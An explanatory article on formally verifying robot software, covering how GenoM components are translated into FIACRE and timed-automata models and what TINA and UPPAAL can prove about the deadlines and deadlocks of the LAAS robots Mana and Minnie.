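# Model checking robot software with UPPAAL, BIP and FIACRE/TINA: what can be verified in deliberation and functional layers

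## Robot software layers and what model checking proves

Model checking uses a computer to prove that a system has the properties its designers want. An engineer writes a model, a mathematical description of the situations the system can be in and the steps between them, and states a property it should have. A program called a model checker then examines every situation the model can reach. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the model from the start in which the property fails. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France founded the field independently in 1981. They later shared a Turing Award, for which they gave the lecture *Model Checking*.

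*Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) reports that model checking had succeeded on computer hardware but was only beginning to be used on software. Robot software is hard to check even compared with other software, because many of its components run at once, share data and have deadlines in milliseconds. According to *Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots* (Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues, 2016), trust in robot software came mainly from test campaigns, good coding practice and sound architecture. In aeronautics and nuclear power, by contrast, the paper says engineers routinely use formal methods (mathematical techniques of specification and proof, including model checking) on the most vital parts.

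### The two layers of a robot's software

Mana is a wheeled robot at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. Four software components steer it. The laser component scans the surroundings every 50 ms and publishes the free space it finds, tagged with the robot's position. The map component merges these scans into a map, also every 50 ms. Every 500 ms, the motion component reads the map and the position and computes a speed that takes the robot towards its goal and around obstacles. The wheel component has two tasks, each of which runs every 50 ms. One passes the latest speed to the motor controller. The other reads the wheel encoders and publishes a new position, which the laser and motion components read.

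These components make up the functional layer, the software that reads sensors, processes data and commands motors. They exchange data through ports, which are shared slots that one component writes and others read. A step that needs a port has to wait while a conflicting step holds it. The system is small, but Foughali and colleagues count nine threads in it, 27 services that a client can request, and more than 35 short pieces of code. LAAS builds such components with GenoM, a tool that generates both the robot's code and its formal models from one specification.

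The deliberation layer is the software that plans, chooses, supervises and monitors the robot's actions. For a robot like Mana, it might be a mission program that has the robot drive to the loading bay, wait for a parcel, bring it back, and abandon the mission if the battery runs low. The program sends the motion component a goal location, waits for a report of success or failure, and selects the next action.

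Within this layer, Félix Ingrand's *Proskill* (2024) separates planning from acting, which means carrying out a plan while the world changes. A planner needs only an abstract description of each action, roughly what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. Acting also requires a skill, a program for carrying out the action. Ingrand's take-off skill for a drone starts only if the battery is good, the drone is on the ground and its position estimate is valid, and it aborts if the battery becomes critical during the climb.

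### States, clocks and runs

A model needs clocks to represent 50 ms periods. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. Its locations are the named places where the machine can be, and edges lead from one to another. *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2006) uses the example of a lamp with three locations: off, low and bright. Pressing the button takes the lamp from off to low and sets a clock y to zero. A second press before y reaches 5 makes the lamp bright, while a later one switches it off. The conditions y < 5 and y ≥ 5 are guards, and the machine can take an edge only when that edge's guard holds. An invariant is a condition that must hold for the machine to stay in a location.

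Formally, a timed automaton is a tuple (L, l₀, C, A, E, I). L is the set of locations, l₀ the initial location, C the set of clocks and A the set of actions. E is the set of edges, each with an action, a guard and a list of clocks to reset, and I assigns each location an invariant. A state is a pair (l, u), where l is a location and u gives the value of every clock. The state changes either when time passes or when the automaton takes an edge.

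- Time passes. After a delay d the state is (l, u + d), provided that the invariant of l holds the whole while.
- The machine takes an edge from l to l′. The reading u must satisfy the guard; the edge's clocks go back to zero, giving a new reading u′; and u′ must satisfy the invariant of l′.

The state space is the set of all states that such steps can reach, starting from l₀ with every clock at zero. A robot model needs several automata running in parallel, one or more per task. Time passes at the same rate in all of them, and they can read and write shared variables and take edges together.

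Guards and invariants are easy to confuse, and an example in the tutorial shows what can go wrong. An automaton has one location, with the invariant x ≤ 3, and one edge that leads back to it, with the guard x ≥ 2. Taking the edge resets x, so the automaton must take it every 2 to 3 time units. If the invariant is removed and the guard is changed to 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, nothing forces the automaton to take the edge. It can let x pass 3, after which the guard never holds again and the automaton is stuck.

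Clocks take real values, so even the lamp has infinitely many states, which a model checker cannot visit one by one. Instead, it groups all the clock values that satisfy a set of inequalities, such as x − y ≤ 5, and treats them as one case. The number of cases is then finite, as long as the model's variables are also bounded.

### Kinds of property

The simplest property to check is reachability, which holds if at least one run leads to a state where some condition p is true. The UPPAAL query for this is E<> p. For example, it can check whether Mana's mission program can ever reach the loading bay. A positive answer is weak because it guarantees only that one such run exists, and Behrmann and colleagues recommend these queries mostly as sanity checks on a new model. It can be more informative to find that a state is unreachable, because this exposes a branch of the program that can never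 run.

A safety property states that something bad never happens. Ingrand (2018), in *Validation and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of an autonomous shuttle whose door must not open while the vehicle is moving. In UPPAAL, such a property has the form A[] p, which means that p holds in every reachable state, or equivalently that no state violating p is reachable. Finding one reachable state that violates p is enough to disprove the property, but UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* explains that showing a state is unreachable requires inspecting the entire state space.

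Deadlock freedom is usually the first safety property that engineers check. A deadlock is a state in which the modeled system can take no further step, however long it waits. Two components that each hold data the other needs would cause one if nothing else in the model could move. But if a timer in the robot model keeps ticking, the model as a whole is not deadlocked, even though the map component may have stopped forever.

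Catching the stuck map component requires a leads-to property, which states that whenever p holds, q holds at some later point. For Mana, p could be "the map task has started its work" and q "the map task has finished it". Every occurrence of p must be followed by q, even if q has held before. UPPAAL's documentation shows how this can fail, using a small automaton that goes from a fault to a recovery and back to work. After the first recovery, the automaton can also leave the fault through a workaround that leads straight back to it. Recovery always remains possible, but the automaton can now loop between fault and workaround forever. This loop is a counterexample to the property that a fault leads to recovery.

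A bounded response property requires that one event always be followed by another within a stated time. The deadline matters because a robot driving at a wall could hit it before a response that is only guaranteed to happen eventually. For example, the wheel component must stop following speed commands within a set number of milliseconds after a stop request. Foughali and colleagues check this by adding an observer to the model, an extra process that starts timing at the request and enters an error state if the response is late. The model checker then determines whether the error state is reachable.

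### A task that overruns its period

Schedulability means that a periodic task always finishes before its next period begins. For example, a task might have a period of 50 ms and run one step of code that can take up to 60 ms. A model of this task, following the pattern that Foughali and colleagues use for Mana, has two automata and a shared flag called tick.

The timer has a clock t. Whenever t reaches 50, the timer sets tick to true and resets t. The task has two locations, idle and running. When it is idle and tick is true, it immediately sets tick to false, resets its own clock x and moves to running. It may return to idle at any time, but the invariant x ≤ 60 forces it to do so within 60 ms. If a new tick arrives while the task is still running, the task has overrun. The property to check is therefore that tick is false in every reachable state where the task is running.

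The checker finds that this is not so and returns the following run.

| Time | What happens | Task | tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The model starts | idle | false |
| 50 ms | The timer ticks | idle | true |
| 50 ms | The task begins its step | running | false |
| 100 ms | The timer ticks again, 50 ms into the step | running | true |

Lowering the limit on the step from 60 ms to 49 ms makes the property hold in every run. The clocks t and x both reset to zero whenever the task begins, so they stay equal while it runs. A running task has x ≤ 49, so t ≤ 49 too, and the timer cannot tick until t reaches 50. With a limit of exactly 50 ms, the property would fail because the step could end at the same instant as the next tick, and the model allows the tick to come first.

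A road test can miss rare overruns. Suppose the real step nearly always takes 20 ms but exceeds 50 ms once in a million cycles, when the surroundings are unusually cluttered. At 20 cycles a second, the robot completes a million cycles in about 14 hours. If the overruns occur independently, an hour-long test has roughly a 93 percent chance of including none. Simulation can also miss them, because each run follows one path through the state space. This is the sense in which *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) calls testing and simulation insufficient on their own for autonomous robots.

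Unlike the road test, the proof applies only to the model, which assumes that the step has a worst-case execution time (WCET) of 49 ms. Foughali, Ingrand and Mallet (2018), in *GenoM3 Templates*, obtained their WCETs by running the components and collecting data. If the step ever takes 55 ms on the robot, the task will be late even though the proof still holds for the model. A counterexample may also depend on a 60 ms delay that the real code never produces.

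### State explosion

A model checker can easily handle two automata, but the number of possible combinations multiplies with each task that runs in parallel. If each of Mana's five periodic tasks had 10 possible states, together they would have 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations. Each of Mana's four components also has a control task that handles requests, and including these four tasks raises the total to a billion. Minnie, a larger LAAS robot, has nine components with 22 tasks in total (Ingrand 2019, *Verification of Autonomous Robots*). On the same assumption, those tasks have 10²² combinations, and a checker that checked a million per second would need about 300 million years to cover them all.

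This growth is the state explosion problem. The figures are upper limits, because tasks wait for one another and many combinations never occur, but they exclude the further states that clocks and data add. A map of 100 by 100 cells, each free or occupied, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, too many for any checker to enumerate. Engineers therefore leave most data out of the model. In the models of Mana, a step that computes a speed is little more than a time interval and a choice between possible next steps. A checker can then prove that the new speed arrives on time, but not that it is a sensible speed.

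### Three toolchains and a claim about where the work lies

Three sets of tools recur in this work. UPPAAL, from the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg, checks networks of timed automata. BIP (Behavior, Interaction, Priority), from the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, models a system as components joined by explicit rules of interaction. A companion tool, D-Finder, looks for deadlocks in the model, and BIP can execute the model on the robot. FIACRE is a language for timed, concurrent systems. Its compiler produces time Petri nets extended with data, in which each step has an earliest and a latest firing time. The TINA checkers, developed at LAAS, then analyze these nets.

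Ingrand, who has used UPPAAL, BIP and FIACRE/TINA, wrote in *Verification of Autonomous Robots, a Roboticist Bottom Up Approach*, the abstract of a 2019 talk, that complete verification of an autonomous robot's software is "out of reach for now". Ingrand argued that most models in the deliberation layer, apart from learned ones, are already amenable to formal verification, so the effort should go into functional components.

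There is a good argument for this claim when it comes to planning. Planning languages have precise definitions, and a planner that searches for a sequence of actions already explores a state space, much as a model checker does. Functional components are typically written in C or C++, with no such model behind them. The claim seems weaker for acting, and some of the evidence comes from Ingrand's own later survey of the field in *Proskill*. Researchers had tried to give a formal meaning to two established acting languages, PRS and TDL, but both efforts stayed mostly theoretical. Most acting systems had no automatic translation into a formal language. These systems may still be amenable to verification, but what people have since proved about actual plans, skills and behavior trees is a better test of the claim.

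The exception for learned models also limits the claim. It excludes perception and any decision-making that comes from training, so the claim applies to less of the deliberation layer as more of a robot's software is learned.

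## How robot components are translated into timed models

To analyze a functional component, a model checker needs a description of the steps the component takes, their order, and how long each can last. Ordinary C or C++ code leaves most of this implicit. GenoM, which LAAS has developed since the mid-1990s, requires programmers to declare it in a specification of the component's structure. They write the algorithms separately, as short C or C++ functions called codels (from "code elements").

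### Inside a GenoM component

A GenoM component offers services, and a client is any program that requests them. In a complete robot, the client is usually the deliberation layer. Some services finish quickly. An attribute reads or sets a parameter, and a function does a short calculation. An activity does longer work, such as driving to a goal.

GenoM automatically gives every component one control task. This task receives requests, checks their arguments, runs attributes and functions, and reports the results to the client. It has to stay responsive, so it hands activities to execution tasks. An execution task is a thread that wakes up periodically or when an event occurs. On each cycle it runs its active activities one after another, then waits for the next cycle.

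The specification also lists which services interrupt which activities. If a client requests an activity that interrupts a running one, the control task delays the new activity until the old one has terminated.

The tasks of one component share parameters and results through its internal data structure, and components exchange data through ports. The specification lists the internal fields and ports that each codel reads or writes. The generated code locks only those fields and ports while the codel runs, and it lets several codels read the same field at once.

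An activity is an automaton in which each state runs one codel. It begins in a state named start. When a codel finishes, it returns the next state, which must be one the specification allows. A state named ether ends the activity. Adding the prefix "pause" to the returned state suspends the activity until the task's next cycle. An interrupted activity goes to its stop state if it has one, and otherwise ends at once.

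A programmer can put a whole activity into one long codel, as Foughali and colleagues point out in their paper on GenoM's templates, but that codel would lock all the data it needs for the entire computation. Splitting the activity into shorter codels lets other tasks use the data between codels and gives the model checker more structure to work with.

### The GotoPosition activity

GotoPosition is the motion component's activity that drives Mana to a goal. It runs in an execution task with a period of 500 ms. Before it starts, the control task runs a 10 ms codel that checks the requested goal. The activity then moves through the following states, according to the specification published by Foughali and colleagues in 2016.

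| State | Work of its codel | Ports | WCET | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | Records the goal | Reads position and map | 50 ms | read_ports, ether |
| read_ports | Copies the position and map into internal data | Reads position and map | 50 ms | compute_speed |
| compute_speed | Computes a speed from the copies | None | 200 ms | write_port, end, path_blocked |
| write_port | Publishes the speed | Writes speed | 50 ms | read_ports, after a pause |
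| end, stop | Publishes a zero speed | Writes speed | 50 ms | ether |
| path_blocked | Publishes a speed after finding no way through | Writes speed | 50 ms | ether |

The slowest codel, compute_speed, uses no ports. If it read the position port directly, it could lock the port for 200 ms, but the wheel component must write a new position there every 50 ms. Copying the data first shortens the lock to 50 ms at most.

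The WCETs also give a rough time budget. The activity's first cycle runs start, read_ports, compute_speed and write_port, which together take up to 350 ms. Later cycles skip start and take up to 300 ms. Both fit into the 500 ms period, but these sums leave out the time that codels spend waiting for locked data. That time depends on what every other task is doing, so a model checker is useful here.

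### Generating code and models from one specification

GenoM generates its output from templates, which are text files with embedded Tcl scripts, much like web pages with embedded PHP. GenoM reads the component's specification and runs the scripts, which can use everything in the specification. In one example from Foughali and colleagues, the template loops over the component's services and writes one branch of a C function for each. For a drone's navigation component, the loop produces a branch for the service that flies to a position, another for the service that adds a waypoint, and so on. A template for FIACRE can use the same information to write a process for each activity.

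GenoM also uses the declared data to determine which codels can run at the same time and which locks each one needs. The running component and the formal model therefore use the same list of conflicts.

Some templates generate components for different middleware, the software that carries requests and data between programs. LAAS mainly uses its own PocoLibs and the widely used ROS. Codels never call the middleware, so programmers can switch middleware without changing them. The formal model, however, depends on the middleware, because PocoLibs components exchange port data through shared memory, which requires locks, whereas ROS components send it over network protocols and need no such locks. LAAS's *Presentation of the FIACRE/Hippo experiment* uses a model of the shared-memory version for offline checking, so a timing proof on that model does not automatically apply to the same components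 under ROS.

The LAAS robot Minnie patrols a parking lot on a Segway base that can reach 8 m/s. Its software has nine components and 22 tasks, and Ingrand counts nine ports, 122 services and 170 codels. The codels make up about 14,000 of the 200,000 lines of code in the components and their libraries. The models of the nine components have about 9,500 lines in FIACRE, 9,000 in UPPAAL and 27,000 in BIP. Writing even one of these models by hand would be slow, and an engineer would have to revise it whenever a component changed.

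### GotoPosition in FIACRE

A FIACRE model consists of processes that run in parallel. Each process has named states, and the keyword "from" introduces the steps it can take in a state. Foughali and colleagues represent a periodic execution task by a timer and a manager, which correspond to the two automata in the earlier overrun example. The timer for GotoPosition's task looks like this, with slightly changed names and times in milliseconds:

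```
process plan_timer (&tick: bool) is
  states counting
  from counting
    wait [500, 500];
    tick := true;
    to counting
```

The ampersand marks tick as a variable that the timer shares with other processes. The line "wait [500, 500]" makes the step happen exactly 500 ms after it becomes possible. In general, "wait [a, b]" allows the step from a to b milliseconds after it becomes possible, and forces it by b unless another step has made it impossible in the meantime. The interval therefore serves as both a guard and an invariant in a timed automaton. A bracket that faces away from its number excludes that number, so ]0, 50] means more than 0 and at most 50.

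The manager has two states, start and manage. In start, the line "on tick" makes it wait until tick is true, and the interval in "wait [0, 0]" makes it react without delay once that happens. It then sets tick to false and, if any activity is active, moves to manage. There it lets the activities run one at a time and returns to start when each has paused or ended. As before, a new tick during this work means an overrun.

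How a codel is translated depends on whether it shares data with codels that might run at the same time. A codel that shares nothing becomes a single state, which the process leaves within ]0, WCET]. For example, in a small demonstration component from *On the Semantics of the GenoM3 Framework* (Foughali, Dal Zilio and Ingrand, 2019), the codel that stops the engine takes no arguments and has a WCET of 1 ms, so its state needs only the interval ]0, 1] and a step to the end of the activity.

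A codel that shares data becomes two states, one for waiting and one for executing. GotoPosition's start codel writes the goal, which a client might be reading through another service. It also reads the position and the map, which other components write. In simplified form, its translation is:

```
from start_waiting
  wait [0, 0];
  on (goal_reader = FREE and pos_writer = FREE
      and map_writer = FREE);
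  goto_start := BUSY;
  to start_executing

from start_executing
  wait ]0, 50];
  goto_start := FREE;
  select
     to read_ports_waiting
  [] to finished
  end
```

The process stays in start_waiting until none of the conflicting codels is running. It then marks itself as busy and starts executing. It checks the other codels' flags and sets its own in a single step, so two conflicting codels cannot both start. In the full model, the process also waits for the manager's permission, and it goes to the stop state if the manager signals an interruption.

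Suppose the timer ticks at 500 ms while the map component is writing the map, and the write ends at 530 ms. GotoPosition waits 30 ms and then executes its start codel, which can end at any time after 530 ms and up to 580 ms. The map component cannot write again until that codel ends, although its period is only 50 ms. A delay in one component can thus delay another, and the model checker has to cover every possible finishing time.

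The keyword "select" introduces a free choice between the alternatives separated by []. The real compute_speed codel uses the map and the position to decide whether to publish a speed, finish, or report a blocked path. The model contains neither the map nor the position, so it allows all three outcomes every time. In some runs of the model, the path is blocked at the first attempt, and in others the robot drives forever without arriving.

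If a task meets its deadlines in every run of the model, the real task meets them whatever the map contains, provided the model's other assumptions hold. But a checker cannot prove from this model that GotoPosition eventually ends, because compute_speed can go to write_port every time it runs. Counterexamples to other properties may also depend on a sequence of transitions that the real code would never follow.

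In a timed automaton, the executing state becomes a location with the invariant x ≤ 50 and outgoing edges with the guard x > 0. The waiting state is harder to translate because the process must leave it the moment another automaton frees the data, and an ordinary invariant constrains only the automaton's own location and clocks. Foughali and colleagues therefore extend timed automata with urgent edges, where no time can pass while the edge can be taken. The BIP version also uses automata with urgent edges and joins them with connectors.

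### Who sends the requests

Most services run only when a client requests them, so a component's model does very little on its own. The FIACRE template can generate a client process that may send any request at any time. It might request GotoPosition twice in a row or send a stop request while the start codel is still running. With this client, the model covers every order of requests that a single component could receive, but not interactions with other components through ports.

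An unrestricted client like this makes the state space large. When Foughali and colleagues combined Mana's four components, they instead used a client that follows a navigation scenario. LAAS's *Documentation for the GenoM3 Fiacre / Tina / Hippo template* describes an option that lets engineers supply their own client, for instance to check a particular initialization sequence. Any proof then covers only the request sequences that the chosen client can produce. If the robot's mission program sends requests in any other order, the engineer has to change the client and run the checker again.

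### What the model leaves out

*Hippo and GenoM* (Dal Zilio, Hladik and Ingrand, 2021) describes the translation as quite precise and says that it "only lacks knowledge about the behavior of codels". That is a large omission, because the codels contain the robot's algorithms. The translation reduces all 14,000 lines of Minnie's codels, and the library functions they call, to time intervals and lists of possible next states.

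The model of compute_speed would be the same if the code steered the robot towards obstacles because of a sign error, confused meters with millimeters, divided by zero when the robot reached its goal, or used the map in the wrong orientation. None of these errors changes the specification, so checking properties of the model cannot reveal them.

Memory errors are worse because they can also invalidate the checker's proofs. These proofs depend on each codel touching only the data in its declared arguments. GenoM's rules require this, but a C function that writes past the end of an array can overwrite another task's data. Two codels that are independent in the model could then interfere. A codel that crashes or loops forever also breaks the model's assumptions, since it never returns a next state.

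### Where the execution times come from

LAAS measures each codel's WCET without the time spent waiting for data, which the model represents separately. Programmers seem to treat these measurements differently. In the specifications, Mana's WCETs are round numbers such as 50 and 200 ms, which look like generous limits, while those in the drone's navigation component include 1,313 and 2,487 microseconds, which look like the longest times measured.

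A measured maximum execution time can be too low, because the slowest case may not have occurred during measurement. Static analysis can avoid this by calculating an upper bound from the compiled program and a model of the processor. This analysis is difficult for the fast multi-core processors on many robots, because caches and competition for memory make execution times hard to predict.

Overestimating a WCET is usually safer than underestimating it. With intervals of the form ]0, WCET], raising the limit only adds runs to the model, so a deadline that holds in all of them also holds when the codel is faster. An overestimate can, however, cause false alarms, in which the checker reports missed deadlines that cannot occur on the robot. Engineers can measure the safety margin by raising a WCET until the checker finds a missed deadline.

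If a WCET is too low, the proof leaves out runs that can happen on the robot. In GotoPosition's first cycle, the other three codels can take 150 ms in total. If compute_speed took more than 350 ms instead of its declared 200 ms, the cycle could overrun its period even without any waiting. An error in the WCET of read_ports could also affect the wheel and map components, because this codel locks ports they need to publish their data.

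Another option in the template documentation makes each codel take exactly its WCET. This reduces the number of runs to check, but it can hide problems, because a codel that finishes early can make another task late. Suppose task A runs a codel for up to 50 ms and then uses the map for 40 ms, while task B needs the map at 45 ms. If A's first codel takes the full 50 ms, B gets the map at once. If the codel finishes at 44 ms, A takes the map first and B has to wait until 84 ms. A model with fixed durations includes only the first run.

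The models make assumptions about processor cores as well as execution times. The 2016 model of Mana gives every task its own core. By 2018 the template let engineers state how many cores the robot has, and it added a scheduler that assigns them to tasks in order of arrival. Tasks in that model keep their core until the end of a cycle, so its results depend on the robot scheduling tasks the same way.

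There is some evidence that such timing assumptions fail in practice. Ingrand's 2019 talk includes a log from the robot Minnie, recorded while an engine executed the BIP model on it and checked the model's timing constraints. The log shows a violation in the GPS component before the experimenters deliberately delayed the lidar component. This means that the robot left the set of runs that the model allows, but the log does not show how large the violation was or whether it mattered for safety.

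### Reasons to trust the translation

Even with correct WCETs, a proof is of little use if the model misrepresents how GenoM's tasks and locks work. In 2016 GenoM had documentation and an implementation but no independent mathematical definition to check the model against. The FIACRE translation was the first formalization of its specifications.

Foughali, Dal Zilio and Ingrand (2019) define the behavior of a GenoM component as a timed transition system, a tuple ⟨U, S, s₀, τ, I⟩. U is a set of variables, and each state in S assigns a value to every variable. s₀ is the initial state, τ is the set of transitions, and I gives each transition a time interval. As time passes, the intervals of all possible transitions move towards zero. For example, the transition that ends compute_speed begins with the interval ]0, 200], in milliseconds. After 120 ms the interval is [0, 80], so the transition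 can happen at any moment and must happen within 80 ms. When a transition becomes newly possible, its interval resets to its initial value.

The report then translates this definition into timed automata with urgent edges and data, and proves the translation sound. Since FIACRE builds on timed transition systems, and UPPAAL and BIP on timed automata, this gives all three toolchains a common reference. However, the definition covers a simplified version of GenoM. The proof relates two mathematical descriptions, so it does not show that the template scripts produce the correct model or that the generated C code follows the definition.

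Such a definition is feasible because GenoM prescribes so much of a component's structure. Every component has one control task, for instance, and follows a finite set of rules for starting and interrupting activities. ROS leaves far more of this to the programmer. According to Foughali and colleagues, earlier attempts to formalize ROS were manual or modeled only message passing. Developers who want automatic translation therefore have to organize their code the way GenoM requires.

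LAAS's template documentation gives a more practical argument that the translation is correct. One template file produces both the model for TINA and a version that the HIPPO engine can execute in place of the regular component. If the translation were wrong, the robot should visibly behave differently. LAAS acknowledges that this is "not a formal proof". A serious mistake would probably show up, but one that matters only when several tasks compete for data in an unusual order could go unnoticed. The two versions also differ in an important way, because HIPPO runs the actual codels where the TINA model has time intervals and free choices.

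Formalizing the software also checks it. In 2016, Foughali and colleagues reported that translating GenoM specifications and their PocoLibs implementation into FIACRE forced them to clarify some implementation choices and fix bugs. They do not say how many bugs they found or how serious they were, but finding them required closely comparing the intended behavior with the code that handles tasks and locks, which every component uses.

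### Proving properties of the codels

Other tools can examine the code that the timed models leave out. Frama-C is a platform for analyzing C programs, and SPARK is a subset of the Ada language with its own proof tools. Both let a programmer give a function a contract that states what must be true when the function is called and what it guarantees when it returns. The tools then try to prove that the code fulfills the contract for all permitted inputs. They can also prove that the code is free of errors such as division by zero and access outside an array.

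A contract for compute_speed could require a map with valid dimensions and guarantee a speed within the robot's limits. A stronger contract could guarantee that the chosen path crosses no cell the map marks as occupied. Neither contract would establish that the map is accurate or limit how long the calculation takes, so the worst-case execution time (WCET) would still have to come from measurement or timing analysis.

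Code-level proofs and timed models can support each other. A proof about a single function normally assumes that no other thread changes its data during the call, which GenoM's locks are meant to ensure. Conversely, a proof that a codel never writes outside its own data justifies the timed model's assumption about which codels can interfere.

Codels are a convenient size for such proofs, averaging about 80 lines on Minnie, but many are harder to analyze than their length suggests. Frama-C is designed mainly for C rather than C++, and using SPARK would mean rewriting the codel. Programmers also have to write the contracts and, for most loops, a condition that stays true on every pass. This work has traditionally limited code-level proof to small, critical programs.

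## Timing properties proved with FIACRE and TINA

TINA (TIme petri Net Analyzer) is a set of programs that LAAS develops for analyzing Petri nets. LAAS/CNRS (2025) announced version 3.9.0 in October 2025. Checking a robot's deadlines takes three programs. The compiler frac turns the FIACRE model into a time Petri net with data, sift builds the net's state space, and selt checks formulas against that state space.

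### From FIACRE to a Petri net

A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add them to others. The marking is the number of tokens in each place. A transition is enabled when the places it draws from hold enough tokens, and firing it produces a new marking. In a time Petri net, each transition also has a time interval, which works like the one after "wait" in FIACRE and is measured from the moment the transition becomes enabled.

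*Real-Time Specification Patterns and Tools* (Abid, Dal Zilio and Le Botlan, 2013) uses an airlock with two doors as an example. Each door has a place that holds a token when the door is open. An open door closes after exactly 4 time units, and ventilation follows for 6 units. Two Boolean variables record which buttons people have pressed. Transitions can test these variables before firing and change them afterwards.

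The output of frac has the same two parts. LAAS/CNRS's *Working with a Fiacre Model* describes them as a file with the net, its intervals and its priorities, and a C file with the operations on variables, which the engineer compiles into a library for TINA. Frac also makes the state space smaller by removing dead code, redundant transitions and variables that hold only temporary values.

The program sift can explore the whole state space and save it, or check a reachability property during exploration and stop at the first violation. For other properties, selt checks the saved state space against a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events along a run. In LTL, "a leads to b" is written [](a ⇒ <>b), where [] means "at every point of the run" and <> means "now or at some later point". If the formula fails, selt returns a counterexample that the engineer can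 replay in a simulator.

### State classes

Because time is real-valued, even a small net has infinitely many states, which TINA groups into state classes. A state class is a pair (m, D), where m is a marking and D, the firing domain, is a set of constraints on the times until the enabled transitions fire. If xᵢ is the time until transition i fires, the constraints have the form

αᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ βᵢ and xᵢ − xⱼ ≤ γᵢⱼ.

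For example, suppose a task with a 50 ms period runs two codels in a row, each taking 10 to 30 ms. Let e be the time until the current codel ends and k the time until the next timer tick. One path through the state classes is as follows.

| Event | Codel now running | Firing domain (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| The task begins its cycle | First | 10 ≤ e ≤ 30, k = 50 |
| The first codel ends | Second | 10 ≤ e ≤ 30, 20 ≤ k ≤ 40 |
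| The timer ticks | Second | 0 ≤ e ≤ 10, k = 50 |

The first codel can end at any time from 10 to 30 ms, which leaves 20 to 40 ms until the tick. The second row covers all these cases. The tick can then come before the second codel ends, because k ≤ e is possible when both lie between 20 and 30. In that case, the codel has at most 10 ms left. The third row represents this overrun, and its firing domain gives the greatest possible delay.

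*Symmetry Reduced State Classes for Time Petri Nets* (Bourdil, Berthomieu and colleagues) gives the general procedure for computing state classes. To fire a transition t, the program adds the condition that t fires no later than any other enabled transition. It subtracts t's firing time from the times of the transitions that stay enabled, gives newly enabled transitions their full intervals, and eliminates the old variables. If the resulting class matches one already found, the program does not explore it again.

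This procedure produces a finite graph whenever the net has finitely many reachable markings. The bounds in a firing domain come from adding and subtracting the endpoints of the original intervals, and they stay within fixed limits. Since the endpoints are rational numbers, the bounds can take only finitely many values within those limits. In a net with data, the variables must also have finitely many reachable values. The method dates from 1983 and is still used outside robotics, for instance in *Modelling and Analysis of Supply Chains using Product Time Petri Nets* (2026).

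A state class constrains the time left until transitions fire, while a clock zone, its counterpart for timed automata, constrains the time since each clock was last at zero. *State Space Computation and Analysis of Time Petri Nets*, by Gardey, Roux and Roux, gives an example where this difference matters. Two transitions alternate, each taking exactly 1 time unit, while a third may fire at any time but never has to. The third transition's clock increases by 2 units each round, so the zones are all different and exploration never ends unless the tool stops distinguishing large clock values. A single state class covers every round, because the third transition can still fire at any time from then on.

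Foughali and colleagues consider state classes typically coarser than zones, meaning that fewer are needed to cover the same behavior. Gardey and colleagues prefer zones and present a zone-based method that they call more efficient. They object to state classes partly because these no longer contain the clock values, which makes timed properties hard to check. TINA itself uses zones for some extensions of time Petri nets, such as priorities.

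### Checking a deadline with an observer

The graph of state classes shows which transition follows which, but not how long each step takes. An LTL formula can therefore require that a stop request leads to a stop, but not that it does so within 100 ms. Metric temporal logic can express such limits, but Abid and colleagues point out that model checking for it is undecidable, so no algorithm can give an answer in every case.

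FIACRE instead offers ready-made patterns, such as "source leadsto target within [d1, d2]". For each timed pattern, frac adds an observer to the model. The observer for this leadsto pattern has four states, here called idle, too_early, watch and error.

| State | What the observer does there |
|---|---|
| idle | Moves to too_early when source occurs |
| too_early | Ignores target for a time d1, then moves to watch |
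| watch | Returns to idle immediately if target occurs, but can move to error once more than d2 − d1 has passed |
| error | Stays there, because the response was late |

Suppose source is a stop request, target is the end of the motor activity, and the limits are 0 and 72 ms. On a request, the observer leaves idle and passes through too_early to watch without delay, because d1 is zero. It returns to idle as soon as the activity has ended. If more than 72 ms pass first, it can move to error; a response at exactly 72 ms is in time. The observer doesn't have to move to error, because the checker only has to determine whether error is reachable.

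A faulty observer could invalidate the result by missing a late response or by preventing a late response that the robot could produce. Dal Zilio and Berthomieu (2015), in *Automating the Verification of Realtime Observers using Probes and the Modal mu-calculus*, address the second problem with probes, which let an observer react to an event without taking part in it. Such an observer can disturb the system only by performing infinitely many steps in no time, and TINA can check for this. To look for missed violations, they connect the observer to a process that can produce the relevant events in any order and with any whole-number delays. This test works for particular time limits, such as 4 and 5 units, and they recommend it for debugging an observer before attempting a general proof.

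### Mana's components one at a time

Foughali and colleagues applied FIACRE and TINA to Mana's laser, map, motion and wheel components. They ran every check on a computer with a 2.7 GHz Intel Core i5 processor and 8 GB of memory. They assumed a real-time platform on which each task has its own processor core.

The first checks covered each component alone, with a client that could send any request at any time. The wheel component was the hardest case because it has three tasks, two of them periodic. To check schedulability, TINA built 10,857,940 state classes in about 18 minutes, and both periodic tasks kept their periods in all of them. The tasks of the other three components also passed, and checking them took less than a minute in total.

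The model represents overruns by recording a tick in a variable, so schedulability can be checked one state at a time, without an observer. TINA can then merge any state class whose firing domain lies inside that of another class with the same marking. The merged graph is usually smaller and preserves the markings, but it no longer represents the possible sequences of events exactly.

They also proved that the map component shuts down safely. Whenever its timer has reached the shutdown state after a kill request, none of its services is still running or being interrupted. The proof took 4 seconds and produced 125,606 classes with 102,512 different markings, so the timing constraints added only about a fifth to the number of cases here.

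### All four components together

In the next model, the four components exchange data through their ports, and the client follows a navigation scenario. Now only the motion component's task, which has a 500 ms period, always finishes in time. The four tasks with 50 ms periods can all overrun.

The declared execution times suggest why. GotoPosition can lock the position port for up to 50 ms, so waiting for it once can take up the wheel component's whole period. Checking the components separately could not reveal this, because no other component was present to lock the port.

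Foughali and colleagues then checked whether a task could block forever while waiting for data. They proved that every task that can be late always finishes once it starts.

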